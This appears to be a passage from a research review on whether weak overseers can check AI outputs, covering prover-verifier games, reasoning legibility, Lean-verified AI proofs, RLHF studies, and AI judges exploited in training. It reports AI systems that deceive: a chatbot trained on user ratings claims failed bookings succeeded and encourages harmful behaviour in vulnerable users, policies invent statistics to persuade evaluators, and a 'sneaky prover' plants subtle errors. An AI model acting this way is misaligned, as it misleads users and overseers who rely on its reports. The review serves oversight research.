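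The proof assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes at equilibrium, which is a large assumption for a weak overseer. The theorem doesn't help if a problem has no solution that a small verifier can check, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find an equilibrium when one exists.

### What happened on school math problems

When Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only for correct final answers, it became very accurate. But its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

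To measure the effect on people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, after excluding four who did no better than chance. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on those from the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimized solutions. The decline was worst on problems the model often got wrong, where people's judgment matters most.

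After checkability training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, although the prover had become much better at math. One problem in the summary asks for the age of a man who is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The starting model wrote Shawna's age as 3² = 9, which is correct but doesn't explain why 3 is squared. After five rounds of training, the prover stated each relationship before using it and wrote 3 × 3 = 9.

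Training for checkable solutions gave up about half of the improvement in accuracy. If accuracy was 60% with the goal of checkability and 80% without it, as Kim and Lee say, the starting model must have solved about 40% of the problems.

It is harder to tell how well people would catch deliberate deception. In early rounds, the sneaky prover could get high scores from the verifier with nonsense. When given a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after 60% were sold, it wrote about the seller's relatives and fate. By the third round, its errors were much smaller. In one problem, two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, at $50 for a gallon that covers 400. The solution set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That meant buying four gallons instead of three, so each roommate paid $100 instead of $75.

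People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. This comes from a pilot study of ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue might explain the decline, but practice can't, since it should have made them better. The main study, with 75 contractors, included only natural mistakes, so it shows that people could judge an honest prover's work, which is a weaker finding than soundness.

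The size of the tax is also uncertain. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and the researchers suspect this happened because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. Part of the tax may therefore come from training one model to be both right and wrong. The measured tax also depends on the comparison model, which was trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training it earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read. It would be more useful to compare two models whose solutions people can judge equally well, but the study doesn't do this.

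All of these results come from one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. The method needs answer keys during training, so a developer can't apply it directly to research plans or policy advice. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they didn't test this. They also note that some correct judgments, such as recognizing a face, are hard to justify in words.

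### Choosing a verifier

The verifier is weak because it stands in for a person, but Kirchner and colleagues found that it can be too weak for training to work. Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover trained against this smallest verifier answered "385 dollars" after repeatedly saying it would define useful concepts.

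Training with a verifier as large as the prover failed differently. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool in later rounds. The researchers suggest that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

Training with a stronger verifier may reduce the loss in accuracy, but it may also make solutions harder for people to follow. The verifier can follow more difficult solutions, so the prover has less reason to simplify them. A developer who wants solutions to be legible to people therefore has to test them on people, because a high acceptance rate from a strong verifier doesn't show that people can follow them.

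The researchers also tested a prover that had no assigned role and was rewarded only for being convincing. They trained it until its accuracy fell below 20%, added its right and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data, and began another round. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, and larger verifiers allowed the prover to reach higher accuracy before that accuracy collapsed. But people's ability to judge the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds.

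That result also comes from the ten-person pilot, which could easily have missed a modest improvement. Even so, making a verifier more robust is different from making solutions clearer to people. The variant also used an answer key to correct the verifier between rounds, an advantage that training on an AI judge's approval alone lacks.

### Solving first and explaining later

Kirchner and colleagues suggest reducing this loss of accuracy by using two models. One could reason in whatever way produces the most right answers, and the other could turn the result into a solution that people can check. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They train a "solver" only for correctness, then freeze it and train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions. The translator must keep the solver's final answer.

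Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be right on every problem, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is right. A model can then be checkable even if it makes mistakes, as long as the verifier rejects them. This separates accuracy from checkability, so we can ask how much improving one reduces the other.

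The translator plays a faithful role, in which it has to argue for the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it sees the answer key and has to argue for something else. In the theoretical version of the game, the faithful translator is supposed to be convincing even when the solver is wrong, and the verifier has to catch the error. The experiment uses a more cautious training reward, which penalizes the faithful translator for a convincing account of a wrong answer.

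Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model, as the solver and translator, and a model with about a fifth as many parameters as the verifier. They tested accuracy on 1,024 school math problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation lowered accuracy by about one right answer in a thousand problems, whereas the ordinary game lowered it by about 35 percentage points. The small loss from translation is not very surprising, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. Almost any translator that followed this instruction would have preserved accuracy, even if its explanations were useless.

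Kim and Lee ran no human study, so they did not test the important question of whether people found the translations easier to check. They report that the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured. In their sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then answered 168. It left out the addition that produces the answer, 42 + 126. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps but answered 126.

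A careful reader can still tell these apart by doing the addition. But the working shown leaves out a sum needed to establish that 168 is right, which the earlier, wordier translation included. This one sample shows that a text can become shorter and more organized, keep the right answer and still be harder to check, though it can't show how common such gaps are.

The translated system also gives wrong answers to 43% of the problems, and its accuracy score doesn't show how often the verifier accepts those wrong answers. A good test would give people 45 seconds, the limit Kirchner and colleagues used, to judge translations of right and wrong answers. If people accepted more of the wrong answers after translation than before, the system would have avoided a loss of accuracy by making its mistakes more convincing.

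The 22.3% for the ordinary game isn't a clean measurement of the tax either. Kim and Lee used a different training algorithm and different models from Kirchner and colleagues, and they gave the sneaky prover the right answers to speed up training. They stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also say that another main cause of the tax may have been that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

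Training a prover to reason privately and then write a proof, with the verifier judging only the proof, would help settle the question. If accuracy returned to about 57%, most of the loss would have come from using one text both to work out the answer and to prove it. If accuracy stayed low, the more likely causes would be the verifier's influence on which answers the prover gives, or the conflict between the helpful and sneaky roles.

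### Does readable reasoning cost accuracy?

Many models now write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. If developers leave this reasoning alone and train only the final explanation to be clear, the legibility tax should be small. But people may also want to read the reasoning itself, for example to see whether a model is planning something harmful, and a rewritten explanation doesn't serve that purpose. Kim and Lee's translator is faithful only in that it keeps the answer, which it could justify with entirely different reasoning.

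Some evidence suggests that keeping a model's reasoning readable lowers its performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) discusses DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards for right answers. The model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When its developers added a penalty for mixing languages, readability improved but performance fell. The paper also cites a study of other reasoning models in which removing passages that looked like nonsense considerably reduced accuracy, so the models were apparently using them.

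They also prove that any limit on how far a model's language drifts from human language limits its expected reward. The proof depends on a broad definition of drift, the difference between the model and human distributions over reasoning and answers together, so a model can drift by changing only its answers. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same kind of reasoning but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is about 0.14. With the same reasoning, the drift rises to about 0.60 at 99.99% accuracy and is infinite at 100%.

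Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model gave humanlike reasoning and then the right answer on problems people usually get wrong, its words would no longer have their usual meaning. But a model could also find a new, correct argument and write it in ordinary English, and that would still be drift under the definition. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that readable reasoning must be less accurate. It also doesn't give the size of any loss of accuracy, which the researchers expect to vary by task. Their experiments suggest that language drifts most when a model has to learn to do something it couldn't do before.

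*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning without any supervision of its format. The paper presents samples of the model's reasoning as structured and readable. The developers chose these samples, so they are limited evidence of typical behavior, but they suggest that rewarding only right answers doesn't always produce unreadable text.

Comparisons between models are mixed too. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They measured how often weaker models could finish the problem correctly when given the first part of each piece. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of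 the four most accurate, came first. These models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation can't show that improving one quality worsens the other. Helping a weaker model finish a problem is also different from helping it spot an error.

Roytburg and colleagues found that short reasoning wasn't necessarily useful. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and came second. A strong model can leave out steps that it doesn't need but a weaker reader does. This is a reason to distrust brevity as a measure of legibility, and the missing addition in the library problem is another.

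People seem to find an explanation written afterward more comfortable to read than the original reasoning. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four user studies, each with a different kind of text. People rated DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning as less interpretable and more mentally demanding than summaries of it, explanations written afterward, or reasoning generated by an algorithm to be correct. Those ratings support giving users separate explanations, but they don't show that people would judge the answers more accurately, because a pleasant explanation may still hide a mistake.

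Together, these findings make it likely that at least part of the accuracy loss comes from requiring one text to both solve the problem and explain the solution. They don't show that solutions can be explained without any loss. Some of the loss may move from the solver's accuracy to the quality of the explanation, which is harder to measure.

### Proofs that people trust before they can read them

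Mathematicians can now be certain of many results without having a readable proof. Lean is a programming language for proofs, with a small program at its core that checks whether each step follows from the rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they don't have to follow the proof to know that it is valid.

*The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 AI-generated results in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, yet Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had understood almost none of the released proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the written proof impossible to read without AI help.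 To get a clear statement of what one central component achieved, she needed an AI model to assemble it from claims scattered throughout the paper.

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is an even more extreme case. Its Lean code runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

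Lean is a weak verifier with very good soundness, in the terms of the prover-verifier game. It has no mathematical insight, but a confident style or a familiar layout can't influence it. But past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit any that remain. Still, none of the AI results with Lean certificates has needed a retraction so far, while several without certificates have.

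Such a verifier makes it possible to select for correct solutions even when people find them hard to follow. This works only when someone can state the goal precisely enough for a program to check whether a solution meets it. People who want to use the ideas in a proof, and not just its result, still need an explanation.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how that explanation can come later. It implies that quantum computers can't offer a very large advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no problems with random inputs. An AI system found a proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he believed the proof before he understood it himself, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had already gone through it and understood it.

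Four of those experts wrote a version of the proof for human readers. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, used public AI models to help them understand the proof, then organized it into four main steps and connected each to earlier mathematics. They accepted looser numerical bounds to make the main ideas clearer, so their version proves a weaker result than the original, which readers can still use if they need the stronger bounds.

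## Do human evaluators approve more wrong answers after training on approval?

Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, so they could penalize math solutions that were convincing but wrong. Training on human preferences usually has no such key. In the best-known experiment on training without one, people accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. But a re-examination found that the model had little chance of learning the right answers on one of the two tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

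There are good reasons to expect human evaluators to approve more wrong answers after a model is trained on approval. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them, while reward models favor longer answers. A policy could gain approval in any of these ways without being right more often.

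### Story questions and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is whether an output is correct, and the human reward is whether a person with limited time accepts it. The training reward comes from an automatic substitute for that person, because asking people about every output would cost too much. The policy is never trained on the human evaluators' verdicts, so it can fool them only if tricks that work on the substitute also work on people.

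One task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One was task-specific and learned from people's verdicts on such answers and arguments. The other was general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

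The other task was to write programs for problems in APPS, a coding benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

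For the story questions, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question and could read the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training.

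| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

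Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% and 76% of those who judged story questions under the two reward models, and 90% of those who judged programs. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049. Evaluators put in as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

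The evaluators' comments help explain what fooled them. The starting policy's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradictory, and some switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. On a question about funding open-access journals, the trained policy made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

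The trained policy's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the starting policy's usually failed the first one. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluators approved only the trained policy's. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

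Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the policy.

### How sure the evaluators were

After the model was trained on approval, evaluators more often accepted its wrong answers to story questions with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in acceptances with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues think evaluators were less certain about the programs because programmers know that difficult code is rarely free of bugs.

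These percentages are not reliable estimates of what the evaluators believed. A proper scoring rule pays people the most, on average, when they report their true confidence, and the study's bonus scheme didn't do this. For story questions, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, however confident they were. For programs, they earned:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
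|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator who had no idea whether a program worked would expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering 50%. The researchers chose these payments to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against reading the answers as probabilities. But the payments were the same before and after training, so they can't easily explain why confidence in wrong answers rose. Many evaluators also chose 75% even though claiming certainty paid better, so they weren't simply maximizing their earnings.

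### Training on the right answers

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe training the policy on true correctness, rewarding it only when it chose the right answer about a story or wrote a program that passed every official test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the substitute rewards. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the substitute rewards caused the problem, because reinforcement learning alone didn't have the same effect.

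The two tasks differed in how well people could judge the results. On story questions, evaluators were often unsure, because the reward did not encourage the policy to explain its answers well. On programs, they became more confident and better calibrated. In school math, by contrast, training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to judge. One plausible reason is that people can run their own tests on a program, and a program that passes every official test will probably pass theirs too.

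### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on the experiment. Chandna and colleagues reran the training on story questions with the general reward model and got a similar result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each trained policy gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of questions.

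A possible reason is that the code cut the stories off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story.

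Under these conditions, the policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not check answers, so training could improve little except how good the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

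To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompt but removed the stories. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from the stories. But accuracy no longer fell as it had with Llama 2, so the fall must have depended partly on the older model or its prompt. They didn't test which.

They conclude that reward hacking was already absent in this last run, but they define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. That definition would not cover a policy whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

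The original researchers defend the limited information as part of the design. The judges in the earlier study that supplied their human verdicts hadn't read the whole story either, and the researchers argue that real evaluators often work with incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions withholding the story.

The defense is partly convincing. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so someone with three minutes has to trust parts of the argument. But that person can still search the passage for a quotation or check one important claim. Training a policy on such a person's judgments would therefore create some incentive to make claims that survive a check. A reward model without access to the story can't provide that incentive.

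### What remains of the result

The finding that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these trained policies still holds, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. For story questions, the experiment shows what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it gives little indication of how often this happens when developers give the policy and the reward model the information they need.

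The programming result is less damaged. About a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and the policy's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task. Even with complete descriptions, a program that passed only two easy tests could earn the full reward, which is a realistic weakness in an overseer.

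The rerun on story questions doesn't show that people would have been safe from persuasive errors, either. The policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how often people accepted those wrong answers. If the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, each wrong answer would have been harder to spot, but there would have been fewer of them because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Evaluators would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and about 20 afterward.

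*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same effect in school math, where the question contains everything needed to find the answer. The researchers examined public versions of the model Tulu 3.1 from successive stages of its training. They took wrong answers that AI raters had accepted without seeing the working, then showed the raters the working. The raters caught 71.7% of these errors from the model before it was tuned on preferences, and 60.2% afterward.

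This supports Wen and colleagues' concern, and nobody designed the training process to produce misleading answers. But the two percentages may cover different problems. If the later model solved more of the easy ones, its remaining mistakes might have been harder to catch anyway. Also, the raters were AI models. In a separate test with competition problems, 19 students judged 83.6% of items correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the working. That test didn't compare stages of training, so it doesn't show whether preference tuning made people worse at catching errors.

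*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. On political questions, vague, noncommittal wording increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unsupported claims and true but misleading statements also became more common. Misleading language could make wrong answers harder to notice, though it isn't the same as a wrong answer that someone accepts.

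### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a policy to mislead people, but they question how often this happens when developers use paid raters. Carroll had already helped lead a study of a riskier source of approval, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to make a booking and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded, like the agent in Lang and colleagues' example that hides a failed installation.

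In another setting, users asked for help with personal problems, and the chatbot could read notes about each user's character. Some users gave high ratings when it encouraged harmful behavior. Even when these were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. One user had shouted at his kitchen staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him find the cause of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

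This would be hard to see in averages. Even if all of the 2% accepted a harmful answer, the share of all users accepting one would rise by only two percentage points. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change either.

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the behavior. Adding conversations from safety training had little effect, even when these made up 75% of the data. They also used another AI model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

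The simulation made manipulation easier to learn in some ways. The researchers instructed some simulated users to reward bad advice, and the notes made those users easy to identify. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would need to reward bad advice. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so targeting a vulnerable rater would be harder.

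OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

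Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway, partly because users in a trial liked it. That trial was a poor check on a reward based on user ratings, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of it both in a trial and in their ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

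The episode shows that flattery can get past a large developer's checks, but it doesn't show how much the new reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish separate tests of each change. OpenAI also didn't report whether users accepted more factual errors.

### Judging in a hurry

Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator of a story question three minutes, so their study can't show how much the time limit contributed to the rise in false positives. A follow-up study could give people either three or thirty minutes to judge the same outputs. If the false positive rate still rose after training when people had thirty minutes, time pressure would not be the main cause.

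People also rush when they have no time limit. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer. The final column below is calculated from the acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

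| Help available | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

With explanations, people spent about 20 seconds less per answer but accepted more than twice as many wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell by only five points, because most answers were right and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. The drop was not statistically significant. A developer who measures only overall accuracy could easily miss the increase in accepted wrong answers.

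The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and professionals might check more carefully. Irons and colleagues also didn't train a model on approval. Their result is about quick, one-sided arguments for accepting an answer, which such training might favor.

Taking longer doesn't necessarily help evaluators judge correctly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People took much longer to respond when the explanations were extremely persuasive, though response times varied widely.

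Some ratings may not reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, the less consistent raters judged content less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The 13-point gap might mean that careless raters approve too much, but part of it could arise because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 also looks consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues mention time pressure as a cause of snap judgments but didn't test it.

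There is mixed evidence for using raters' speed to measure their confidence, on the theory that people decide quickly when one answer is clearly better. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements and found that raters disagreed more when reading times were long. But they agreed more when they reread an answer, which also takes time.

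*ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time only weakly indicates how strongly people prefer an answer. One possible reason is that some raters are always fast and give poor labels. If so, a developer who kept the fastest verdicts, assuming they were the most confident, would be training the reward model on labels from the least careful raters.

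## How far does training against an AI judge exploit its mistakes?

An AI judge can score every output during training, which gives a policy many chances to find the judge's mistakes. Wang measured the effect on school math problems. Training against the best judge in the study more than doubled the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, without making the policy more accurate. The weakest judges ended up accepting about 99% of wrong answers.

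### Starting from calibrated scores

Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight different judges in twelve combinations. Before reinforcement learning, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 problems held out from training. The judge's score was the entire reward, with no KL penalty. Each judge stayed frozen during training and saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key.

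Wang calibrated the judges on the starting policies' solutions, then set an acceptance threshold for each policy and judge pair so that 80% of the starting policy's correct answers passed. The judge and threshold stayed fixed, so any later rise in the false positive rate must come from a change in what the policy wrote.

Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing, and a judge with an AUC of 1 scores every right answer above every wrong one.

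The table shows six of the twelve combinations. The final false positive rates are averages over training steps 101 to 150.

| Policy | Judge | AUC at start | False positive rate | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.87 | 0.22 to 0.54 | 61% to 61% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.81 | 0.36 to 0.78 | 61% to 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.98 | 61% to 43% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 to 0.47 | 33% to 33% |
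| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 to 0.89 | 33% to 21% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 to 0.99 | 33% to 2% |

When the larger policy trained against the 7B Qwen judge, the judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose from 66% to 78%. The policy's accuracy stayed at 61%, so by the end at least 17 of every 100 answers were both wrong and accepted. The smallest OLMo-2 judge accepted nearly every answer by step 150, although the policy trained against it solved 2% of the problems.

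The rise in the false positive rate from 0.22 to 0.54 is slightly too large, because Wang's program sometimes picked the wrong number out of a solution and marked a right answer wrong. Wang checked 50 answers from this combination that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and 12 were right. With a more generous marking rule, the final false positive rate is about 0.5, still more than twice the starting rate.

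### A comparison with training on true answers

The larger policy's accuracy stayed flat because of the AI judge's reward, not because such a small model had nothing more to learn in 150 steps. When Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6).

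When trained on the answer key, the smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so it may not have improved at all. Its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is therefore no evidence against the judge. Its fall to 2% under the smallest OLMo-2 judge does count against that judge, because training on the answer key caused no comparable drop.

Accuracy on the training problems gave a misleading impression of rapid learning. It rose in eleven of the twelve combinations, and went from 51% to 74% for the larger policy under the 3B Qwen judge. The policy's training answers were sampled with some randomness, while on the held-out test it always picked the most likely next word. After 50 steps, Wang tested both methods on the held-out problems. Accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling but only 3.5 points with the most likely words, a gain small enough to be chance.

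The policy had mostly become more consistent about giving answers it already favored. That helps anyone who receives a randomly sampled answer, but it isn't much of a gain in ability. It also happened early in training on the answer key, so it isn't a sign of reward hacking. A developer who wants to know whether a policy has learned anything should test its most likely answers on new problems.

### What the accepted mistakes look like

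Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent, ordinary-looking solutions, like the one that adds 5, 8 and 28 drawings and gets 31. The policies didn't fool the judges with gibberish or magic phrases. Wang sorted 220 of the accepted wrong answers by their first error. In 127, the plan was wrong, such as leaving out a step or multiplying instead of adding. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity in the problem. Most of the rest were right answers that the program had mismarked or answers to problems with a debatable answer key.

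Length doesn't explain the result. Against the 3B Qwen judge, accepted wrong answers from the smaller policy averaged 124 tokens, compared with 146 for rejected ones. The smallest judge, a 0.6B model, however, accepted 97% of wrong solutions that hit the length limit before finishing, so it almost certainly wasn't checking the reasoning.

These errors are partly specific to the judge. When Wang had a Llama judge rescore the answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge, the Llama judge's false positive rate was about the same as usual. It was somewhat higher on answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges. An independent judge could therefore help check a trained policy, provided its score isn't part of the reward. Otherwise, training would reward answers that fool both judges.

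### How much a better judge helps

Judges with a higher AUC at the start tended to be exploited less. To compare judges with different starting false positive rates, Wang calculated how much of the distance from its starting value to 1 each rate covered. A rise from 0.22 to 0.54 covers about 41% of that distance, and the rise from 0.56 to 0.98 covers about 97%. Across the twelve combinations, this measure had a correlation of −0.69 with starting AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so the relation could be strong or quite weak.

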